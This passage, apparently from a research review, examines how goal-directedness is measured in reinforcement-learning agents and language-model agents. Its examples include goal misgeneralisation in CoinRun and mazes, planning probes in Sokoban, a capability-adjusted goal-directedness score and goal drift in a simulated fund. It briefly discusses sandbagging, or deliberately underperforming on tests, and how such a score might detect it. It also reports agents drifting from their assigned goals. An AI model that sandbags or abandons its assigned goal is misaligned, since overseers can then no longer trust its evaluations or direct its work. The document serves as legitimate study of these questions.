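V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where M(s, s′) is how often it expects to be in s′ after starting from s, and R(s′) is what s′ is worth now. If the food in s′ becomes worthless, the value of every place leading to it falls at once, and the animal passes the devaluation test. If someone blocks the path to s′, M stays out of date until the animal has explored the new routes. *Predictive representations* points out that the early devaluation studies in effect changed only rewards, so this shortcut explains their results as well as true planning does.

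### What a frozen network can respond to

Devaluation is hard to apply to a trained network. If the network's weights are fixed, setting the reward to zero after training doesn't change its behaviour. It will keep steering the mouse to the cheese, like an overtrained rat, even if it represents the cheese internally as its goal. A rat can tell from its hunger or nausea that food has lost its value, but the network usually has no equivalent signal. This version of the test would therefore classify every such network as habitual.

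One solution is to make the change visible in the network's input. A language-model agent can read that an outcome is now worthless or see that an object has lost its use. Even so, the agent Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes fetched a key when there was no door to open. Another solution is to train the network a little further on the outcome alone.

Schulz and Scheuber have designed, but not run, an experiment that allows for both. Two identical copies of an agent learn by trial and error which responses to which cues earn which rewards, one training briefly and the other for a long time. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent it is worthless, and tests both copies without feedback. If only the long-trained copy keeps responding, and it still encodes what each response earns, that points to habit. If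 both copies keep responding and neither encodes what the responses earn, the problem is weak goal-directed control.

Schulz and Scheuber do not think this behaviour would be conclusive, since a system can solve a simple task in many ways. They would also silence the pathway that links the cue directly to the response, if the network has a distinct one, and see whether the agent becomes sensitive to the outcome again. Language models need another control because their training data includes descriptions of habits, which they may reproduce in their behaviour. For this control, Schulz and Scheuber suggest a copy of the model that is given the training history as text but is not trained.

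Researchers have, however, tested the effect of contingency on sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. If contingency made no difference, this would happen by luck about once in 65,000 experiments. But the experiment measured later learning and did not test whether a trained agent stops acting when its actions no longer bring rewards. Rewards unrelated to actions also change a network's weights in arbitrary directions, which might slow later learning even if the model does not detect a lack of control.

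### Adapting to different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use the same idea to define agency in *Discovering Agents*. They count a system as an agent if its policy would change when its actions led to something different. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an advantage over the test in *Agents and Devices*, which uses only a system's actual behaviour and might count the rock as an agent.

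Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. An experimenter can now change either of two things. If the cheese is usually on the left, choosing left becomes the better option. If the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose, left is again better, because the mouse will probably slide right.

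A mouse that wants cheese should switch to left in both cases. A mouse that wants to be in the right-hand square should switch only when the ice changes, and one that always goes right should never switch. These interventions can therefore identify the goal as well as the agent, much like moving the coin and adding a wall in the five-cell corridor. Kenton and colleagues use this reasoning in an algorithm that, under certain assumptions, identifies from such experiments which variables are decisions and which are the objectives of those decisions.

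But the mouse must know about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before a system settles on its policy from those made afterwards. The mouse can learn to allow for the ice if it is different in every round, but if it is different in only one round, after the mouse has finished learning, even a mouse that wants cheese will go the wrong way.

Under this distinction, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if someone replaced the room's heater with a cooler, it would still switch the device on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for a cooler. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but that the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer adapts.

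That verdict depends on what counts as adapting. A maze network that sees a new wall takes a different route, although its rule for turning pictures into moves has not changed. If someone swaps the effects of the left and right commands and nothing in the picture shows it, the same network will keep walking the wrong way until someone retrains it. A language-model agent that reads the results of its commands might notice the swap and compensate without any change to its weights. Someone dealing with a finished system needs to know which changes it can detect and respond to without retraining. Adaptation during training explains why the system's behaviour suits its surroundings, and lets us predict what would happen if the developers retrained it elsewhere.

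### Does the history of training matter?

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reaches the opposite conclusion about finished systems. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an agent is roughly a system that has learned to respond selectively to features of its surroundings. A bird that has learned to eat red pellets is an agent by this definition, but so is AlexNet, a network trained to label photographs, which doesn't seem to pursue anything.

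Butlin thinks the missing element is sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the network receives the correct label for each photograph and its answer does not affect which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, and the system has to learn which actions lead to states where rewards are available.

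A common algorithm, Q-learning, shows how this works. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and corrects it after each step by some fraction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the best action there, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose all estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the algorithm corrects the whole error each time. One action at a junction earns nothing but leads to a state where the next action earns 10. On the first run, the estimate for the later action rises to 10. On the second, the error at the junction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the system comes to prefer this action to one that earns 5 immediately and leads nowhere.

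For Butlin, an output is an action if it results from a learning process of this kind, so a system stays an agent after its training ends. A network trained by supervised learning to copy that system's moves exactly is not an agent, because its training never took account of what the moves led to. If the copy were perfect, no behavioural test on the two finished networks could distinguish them. But a test could distinguish the training processes by changing what the actions lead to. Reinforcement learning would then produce a different policy, while supervised learning would reproduce the old one until somebody changed the examples.

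Butlin explains well why reinforcement learning tends to produce goal pursuit, but an agent's history matters less to someone who wants to predict a finished system. A perfect copy of a trained agent would be just as hard to stop as the original, whatever its history. The account is still useful for distinguishing between language models. Butlin argues that a model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because its outputs during training do not affect its later inputs. By the same criterion, language models also trained by reinforcement learning on long sequences of actions probably are agents.

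### The coin, the corner and the keys

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. They trained each agent in one kind of surroundings, then changed something the agent could see and tested it. Like the rat at the empty lever, the agent could not relearn during the test.

| Task | During training | In the test | What the agent did |
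|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end of the level | Coin at a random place | Generally ignored the coin and went to the end |
| CoinRun with an open wall | Solid wall at the end | Agent can pass through the wall | Passed through and continued right, 114 times out of 114 |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese at a random place | Went to the corner |
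| Maze with two objects | Yellow diagonal line at a random place | Yellow gem and red diagonal line | Went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun, a video game, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues could rule out a general loss of competence because the agent still avoided the obstacles when they put the coin somewhere else.

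Counting coins would have given a misleading result. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, since the coin is often on the way. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. When the trained agent missed the coin, it went on to the right-hand end and jumped up and down there indefinitely, with the coin to its left.

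Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent is heading for the wall or simply going right, because it would make the same run in either case. The test with the open wall distinguishes the two, because an agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped or come back, and this one never did.

The critic, a second component of the training algorithm that estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the policy's training, had learned something different from the policy. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference, even though the developers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin. When the agent went through the open wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going right. The critic's estimates would therefore have wrongly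 suggested that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

Position can't explain the agent's choice in the maze with two objects, because the yellow line was in a random place during training. The agent had to choose between the right colour and the right shape, and it usually chose colour. To test how much such a preference depends on chance in training, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds, and plotted each agent's preferences against its ability. In these small mazes, a trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach a goal, and an agent moving at random took 96. An agent that needs nearly 96 steps does little better than random movement, so it may touch one object more often than the other without preferring it.

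The keys-and-chests game tests whether an agent has confused a means with an end. Opening a chest uses up a key and is the only way to earn a reward. Collecting every key is sensible when there are few of them. When there were twice as many keys as chests, half the keys were useless, but the agent still collected every key first, which delayed the reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. The researchers suggest that keys are easier to learn about than chests because they give more frequent signs of progress.

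These tests are better at ruling out the intended goal than at identifying the actual one. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals may also fit, and the open wall excludes only one of them. They also applied the calculation from *Agents and Devices* to a grid where any accessible square could be the goal. The calculated probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation can therefore distinguish competent pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence, at least when the list of possible goals is short.

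### When wrong goals arise

A little variety in training can make a large difference. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level during training, the agent later found coins anywhere. In the maze, the researchers gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be. Results improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

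Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions in training may not correct a wrong goal. If the best possible score in each maze is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average score, it can leave the wrong goal in place.

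As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. The corner-seeking mouse has low average regret but may have a regret of 1 in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere. A program that keeps selecting the levels with the highest regret will train the mouse on many such mazes, until going to the corner no longer scores well. They prove that a policy whose worst regret is close to the lowest achievable cannot do much worse than the best policy in any mixture of the available levels.

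They tested both methods on three tasks: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels that separated the right goal from the wrong one between one in 100,000 and one in ten. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10 per cent for the corner and for keys and chests, and about 1 per cent for the dish. In the corner task, every regret-based method worked at 1 per cent. The strongest version, which could make small changes to levels and calculated regret exactly, worked in all three tasks, even at the smallest share above zero.

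The best possible score can rarely be calculated exactly outside such small worlds, so the practical versions estimated it from the highest score the agent had ever reached in that level. With many keys and few chests, the agent seldom scored well by luck, so the estimates were poor, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. If no available level separates the two goals, selecting levels cannot help, though a program that can edit levels may create one that does. The method also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual cases that developers are most likely to overlook.

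In 2026, Brown and Young's agents chose fairly consistently even between objects that training had never paired. This suggests that a network will have some preference even where training provides no reason for one, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to be a general remedy.

Regret could also help with testing. An observer normally has to think of a rival goal before designing a situation that separates it from the intended one. A program that searches for levels where an agent's regret is highest could find some of these situations by itself. The observer would still have to check whether the agent failed because it was pursuing another goal or because the level was too hard.

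### Thinking time in Sokoban

Planning means choosing actions by predicting their consequences. Sokoban is a good test of planning because a box pushed into a corner can never come out, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the game without giving it a model of the rules or a search program. They then looked for three behavioural signs of planning: success in new situations, learning from little data, and better results with more time to compute.

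The network solved 99 per cent of new levels of the standard kind. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. When a version was trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller network. These results make memorisation unlikely, but the network might have learned good rules of thumb that also work on new levels.

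Giving the agent extra time to think is a more specific test, and it doesn't require a measure of distance to the goal. The researchers blocked the agent's actions for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. A rule that turns each picture directly into a move would gain nothing from seeing the same picture again. With the extra time, the network solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, but a simpler network with memory did not improve.

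In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a similar gain of 4.7 per cent from six extra steps, and a slight decline beyond sixteen. The gain was larger on levels with longer solutions. In levels that the network solved only with extra time, it tended to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

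They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. The agent seems to have been using the extra steps to compute, though any comparison with the best possible moves would count them as wasted. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, standing still replaced many of the circling steps. Circling can have another explanation, however, because the agent also walks in circles until time runs out once a level has become unsolvable.

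Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself inside a network of this type. They trained simple classifiers on the network's activity to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate while the agent was forced to wait for five steps.

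To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally took the short one. They then altered the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one. Making this change in the last of the network's three layers led the agent to solve the level by taking the longer route itself in 98.8 per cent of cases, and by moving a box along the longer route in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases, respectively.

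These levels were specially designed. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that altering a box's planned direction changed the move as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases, while altering the agent's own direction did so in only 7.1 per cent. The plan therefore seems to be mainly about boxes. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. The agent therefore persisted after a disturbance to its plan rather than to its position.

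It is less clear how the network arrives at its plans. Bush and colleagues think the process strongly resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of such a mechanism, including a way of cutting back a route that meets an obstacle. The 2024 study found no sign that the network compares complete plans by their value. The label "model-free" is a poor guide to behaviour, since the Sokoban network learned without a model and still plans. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that neuroscientists have often equated model-free learning with habit, but that more recent accounts question this and link habit to repetition instead.

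Bush and colleagues also show examples of the network planning in levels where walls appear and disappear. This comes close to Tolman's experiment, since the network's weights are fixed and it must respond to a change in the available routes. But these are individual examples without a success rate. A closer equivalent would block a stretch shared by the best and second-best routes and count how often the agent goes straight to the third.

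## Separating unwillingness from inability in language models

A language-model agent that does badly at a task may be unable to do better, or it may have the ability and not use it. A score for the whole task does not show which. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024) had two models run a simulated business and scored them by profit in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell behind GPT-4o largely because it kept going over budget. GPT-4o did badly only when the most profitable choices were illegal or against company values, possibly because of its safety training. A low profit could therefore come from poor budgeting or from something more like a refusal. The researchers deliberately prioritised competence in their score because an agent that is bad at pursuing a harmful goal is less dangerous.

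Inability can also make a model look safer than it is. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested whether agents that operate a computer would pursue a task regardless of whether it was feasible or safe. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B, fully carried out the undesirable behaviour in only 21.1 and 17.7 per cent of cases, which the paper attributes to limited capability rather than better judgement.

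### Tests of motivation in people

Psychologists who study motivation largely avoid the problem by choosing tasks that almost anyone can do. The progressive ratio task, which Hodos proposed for animals in 1961, requires more and more work for the same reward. *Understanding Motivation with the Progressive Ratio Task* (Chen, Breitborde and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which people see two numbers on a screen and pick the larger. The first 50 cents take 6 correct answers, the next 50 cents take 12, and the seventh payment takes 500. Participants can quit the series at any time and move on to a similar one for 25 cents, then to one for 10 cents. The comparisons never get much harder, so someone who quits has probably decided that the reward isn't worth the work.

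The usual score is the breakpoint. It averages the logarithm of the number of answers required per cent for the last set a person completed and for the next one. For someone who gives up during the second set, it is

(log₁₀(6/50) + log₁₀(12/50)) / 2 ≈ −0.77.

Two people can have the same breakpoint for different reasons. *A progressive ratio task with costly resets reveals adaptive effort-delay tradeoffs* points out that larger sets also take longer, so people may stop because they dislike the effort or the delay. Chen and colleagues modelled each decision to quit and found that people with schizophrenia lost motivation as time passed, regardless of how much work the reward required.

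### Measuring an agent against its own abilities

Few tasks worth giving to a language model are easy enough to take ability for granted. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues estimate ability separately and adjust for it. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

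GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return given the agent's capabilities − random return).

A return is the total reward from one attempt, averaged here over many attempts. Suppose an agent acting at random would earn 13 points, the agent being tested would earn 18 if it fully used its abilities, and it actually earns 16. Its goal-directedness (GD) is then (16 − 13)/(18 − 13), or 0.6. If a perfect player would earn 23, comparing the agent with that player, without adjusting for the agent's abilities, would give only (16 − 13)/(23 − 13), or 0.3. A weaker agent that earned 16 and could not have done better would have a GD of 1.

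The formula has the same form as Lee and McShea's measure of persistence, except that an agent gets the top score for using all its ability, even if it makes mistakes. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated the agent's abilities.

### Building towers

Everitt and colleagues estimated what an agent could achieve by breaking a task into parts and testing each part alone. They used a simulated table with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high.

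| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating one block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing possible divisions, calculating heights, picking the best division from a list |
| Plan and execute | Work out the best division and build it despite disturbances | The same three, plus building specified towers |
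| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

Measurements were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. The instructions explained this and said that a model could take unlimited measurements to improve its estimate. The building tasks had two kinds of disturbance. Each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the simulation had a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

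The next step is to simulate an agent that fully uses its separately tested abilities. For information gathering, the simulation takes the true block heights from one of the model's runs and adds an error to each, drawn from the errors the model made when asked only to estimate a height. Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.5 and 8.2 cm high and the errors are +0.1, −0.3 and +0.2. The estimates are then 9.1, 8.2 and 8.4, so the simulated agent stacks the first and third blocks and builds a 17.2 cm tower instead of the possible 17.5 cm. The average over 10,000 such simulations is the best return given the agent's capabilities. The random return comes from stacking two blocks at random.

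The simulation for dividing blocks into towers works similarly. It draws the number of divisions the model listed (five blocks can be divided in fifteen ways), generates that many at random, adds the model's errors in calculating heights and picks the division that looks best. It then misplaces as many blocks as the model did when picking a division from a list. In the building tasks, it also adds the model's building errors.

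The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025. Two came from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and three from Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 1.5). Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with each number of blocks. The researchers excluded runs that went on too long, usually around 100 steps. This happened mainly with the smaller models, and it may have inflated their results if some of them had lost track of the goal.

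### What the models left unused

Most models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They still seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, but the difference was too small to be certain. Several models reached full goal-directedness on the cognitive-effort task.

Goal-directedness (GD) scores often did not match the quality of the towers. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still had very high GD because they built as well within that task as they did when tested on building alone. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers but did no better than the others on the plan-and-execute task, so their GD was lower.

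The most common shortfall was in measuring. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring height was only a step towards building something. With five blocks, neighbours in order of height differ by 0.83 cm on average, while a single reading of a 7.5 cm block has a standard deviation of 0.75 cm. One reading per block will therefore often produce the wrong order, and averaging four readings would halve the typical error. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro took a single reading of each of five blocks, wrote that it should probably take more, and then built suboptimal towers without doing so.

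Taking fewer readings can be sensible. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, took three more readings of the two that seemed tallest, and built the best possible tower. Measuring the short blocks again would have wasted effort. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that measuring less would be justified if the models still arranged the blocks optimally, but most did not.

They suggest that models may be less likely to rush a subtask at the end of a larger task than one at the beginning. Feedback could be another reason, since the simulation reports when a model has picked up the wrong block but not when its estimate of a height is too rough.

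The researchers also tried to change how hard Gemini 2.0 Flash worked at information gathering by adding a line to its instructions. "Really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Neither line taught the model anything about blocks, so these changes are good evidence that ability was not the only limit. Even with encouragement, the model remained far below its estimated capability, which is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect overall score. Part of the reason may be that small differences in height have a large effect on GD. With three blocks, the best tower is on average only 1.25 cm taller than a random one.

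### Rebuilding and measuring again

Two simpler tests check whether the main score reflects something like persistence. In the falling-tower test, the model has to stack fifteen blocks, but wind knocks the tower down at some point, and the model can stop or start again. One version of GPT-4 stopped after its tower fell at five blocks. Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell at eleven blocks, and the model started again and reached fifteen. Among the models in the main study, those more inclined to rebuild also tended to have higher GD, except that the Gemini models did not rank in the same order on both measures.

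GPT-4 may have stopped because it expected to fail again, rather than because it lacked motivation. In the simulation, the models were told that strong winds were making construction very difficult, and GPT-4 gave this as its reason for stopping.

The other test counts how many readings a model takes when its only job is to estimate a height. It resembles the progressive ratio task because each further reading improves the estimate by less than the one before. The median number of readings also put the models in roughly the same order as GD, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The way GD is scored does not guarantee this agreement, because a model that measures carefully when tested alone is held to a higher standard on the whole task. The order was much less clear with the mean, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command. A test that only counted readings could not distinguish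 such repetition from exceptional persistence.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, because the models also ranked similarly across the four main tasks. That is plausible, but they studied only eight models in one simulated world, and they would like to see hundreds of tasks from many domains.

### Does testing the parts reveal full ability?

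A model can stop measuring too early even when measuring a block is its only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings and was off by 0.20 cm. The typical error with thirty readings is about a third of the typical error with three. GD treats the error a model settles for as the limit of its ability, so a model that is equally careless on the subtasks and the full task scores 1.

Everitt and colleagues assume that small subtasks take less goal-directedness than larger tasks, and they argue that the gap they found supports this. The gap shows that models use more of their ability on the subtasks than on the larger tasks, but it doesn't show that they use all of it on the subtasks. The goal-directedness score (GD) may therefore overstate how fully a model uses its abilities.

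This also limits how well GD could detect sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. *GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, suggests that unexpectedly low GD could be a warning sign, but this sign would appear only if a model held back more on the whole task than on its parts.

The measure also assumes that combining the parts adds no difficulty. If a model doesn't see how they fit together, its low score reflects poor planning. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right approach, although in three of the tasks some needed a hint that the first division they thought of might not be the best.

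Other research suggests that combining steps can be hard in itself. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) looked at problems whose steps a model could solve separately. The smallest Llama 3 model still failed 72 per cent of the combined problems, and the largest failed 39 per cent. Each combined question in *AgentCoMa* (2025) has a commonsense step and an arithmetic step. Models answered 51 per cent of these questions correctly on average, 29 points less than their performance on the separate steps would suggest. The gap was as large for reasoning models as for others.

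These failures involve short questions with no tedious work to skip, so unwillingness seems unlikely to explain them. They could account for part of GPT-4o's low score on the plan-and-execute task, but they are a less convincing explanation for information gathering, where the models only had to combine height estimates and visibly took fewer readings.

### Long contexts and earlier mistakes

A larger task also gives a model more text to process, which can make its answers worse. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, so that the context was at least as long as in the original task. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves, so context length does not fully explain their weaker results on the original task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did get worse in long conversations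 in some settings.

But this check, which asked for the height of each block in turn, both broke the task into steps and prompted the model to put effort into each measurement. The improvement is compatible with a model that had been making too little effort and with one that had trouble keeping track of its plan.

Mistakes that stay in the conversation can also cause a model to make more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so they only had to carry out the steps. Models became more likely to make errors after earlier ones, and the length of the context did not fully explain the increase. Larger models were no less affected. Testing each subtask in a fresh conversation would miss this effect. Recent reasoning models did not show it, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the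 next best.

Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but left them out because the models often made up the simulation's replies instead of waiting for them. The results therefore provide little evidence about reasoning models, which may fail for different reasons.

### Knowing what to do and not doing it

A model can also choose the wrong action even when it has the right information and no apparent reason to hold back. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 27B a set of buttons with unknown average payoffs and 50 presses in which to earn as much as possible. They told it to use a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to rarely tried buttons, since one of them may be the best.

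The model correctly worked out which button to press 87 per cent of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. In another 58 per cent, it pressed the most promising button it had already tried. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm. Its main weakness was therefore gathering information, as with the models that measured blocks too few times.

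Reinforcement learning on a smaller version of the model led it to try more of the buttons, and a bonus for pressing new ones raised the share it tried from about 50 to 70 per cent. "Unwilling" may be the wrong word for a model with this problem, since nothing suggests that it preferred a lower payoff. "Unable" is not quite right either, because its own reasoning already contained the correct answer.

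In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning model that Arghal and colleagues had tested on grids. They decoded the model's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open from its internal activity, and inferred how much it valued each situation from its choices. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses by making its chosen move instead of the best move given those decoded beliefs.

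Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned, although its decoded beliefs became less precise. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the gap will be wrong if the inferred values are wrong. Those values predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance, and 45.2 per cent afterwards.

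The model's answers to direct questions are more persuasive. In three cases, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. Arghal and colleagues also found 161 points at which the model's preferred move changed from good to bad while it was reasoning. In 66 of them, all six of its reports about its current situation were correct both before and after the change. False beliefs don't explain these mistakes, though they may explain many of the others in the study.

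### Effort in later models

The block tasks are now too easy to be much use for testing newer models. *GDM paper* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 scored over 95 per cent and GPT-4 over 70 per cent, which leaves almost no room to detect an improvement. Harder tasks would have to divide into parts just as neatly, and few realistic ones do. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, reports that agents which get most individual tool calls right still frequently fail the whole task, but this result alone doesn't show whether the agents were trying.

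*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often left out whole sections when answering questions with several parts, although they could write long answers when the instructions pushed for detail. But they left sections out in every condition tested, and a model that can write at length may still be unable to supply the missing parts. The paper suggests that training for concise answers may be responsible. Everitt and colleagues raise a similar possibility for the block tasks, since a model trained to finish quickly has a reason to stop measuring, and GD measures only its pursuit of the goal in the instructions.

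Doing less can also be efficient. In *No Reset* (2026), agents carried out several tasks in a row without starting a new conversation. By the second task, while still far from their context limit, they took fewer turns and wrote less than agents that started afresh. This was partly because they shifted towards writing short programs to process results, which saves work but can hide shortcuts. Runs succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time when the program assumed a fixed limit on the number of results, compared with 86.7 per cent when it checked that it had retrieved everything. The shortcut may not account for the whole difference, because the tasks and models may have differed between the two groups.

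*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated, with language models, a psychology experiment in which participants fill nets and can stay with one goal or switch to another. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck to their goals about as much as people did. Other models were much more or much less persistent, and one, Centaur, switched more often than the task required.

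*Push Your Agent* (2026) tested persistence by asking agents for a certain number of distinct pieces of work and having a separate program check each one, so that early stops, duplicates and false claims of completion could be counted separately. In one group of tasks, agents completed none under a standard controller (the software that runs the agent's loop) and none under a controller that added a check on declaring the work finished. With a controller that kept track of the work still to do, they completed between 25 and 50 per cent. The check on finishing should have helped if stopping early had been the only problem, so the agents seem to have needed help keeping track of the work at least as much as a push to continue.

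## Conflicting aims, long tasks and replayed incidents in language-model agents

An agent can pursue its assigned goal at first and then gradually stop. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested language models for this by having them manage a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock was either profitable with high emissions or less profitable with low emissions, so every purchase served one goal at the expense of the other. An observer could therefore see which goal a purchase served without defining a final state or asking the model what it was trying to do.

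Some agents also faced pressure to change course from news about struggling strategies and successful competitors, emails from unhappy stakeholders, and distracting technical questions. The news and emails favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to adopt it. Once an agent began to drift, it also saw articles praising its new direction.

### How far the agents drifted

For each run, Arike and colleagues calculated

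drift = b − e,

where b is the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when there is no pressure, and e is the share when there is. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, drift is 0.2. Comparing an agent with itself means that one which always picks stocks badly does not count as drifting. However, a run in which e is higher than b scores 0, which pushes the average up. An agent that finished ten points above its baseline in half its runs and ten points below in the other half would have an average drift of 0.05, although it had not drifted overall.

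When the instructions simply stated the goal, all four models drifted, with scores from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Among the profit-maximisers, the stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Forgetting probably explains little of this drift. A fund manager who hears repeatedly that the fund is poisoning groundwater might reasonably conclude that the employer doesn't want profit at any price. Arike and colleagues noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. Drift nearly disappeared when the researchers added that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the agent should ignore emissions.

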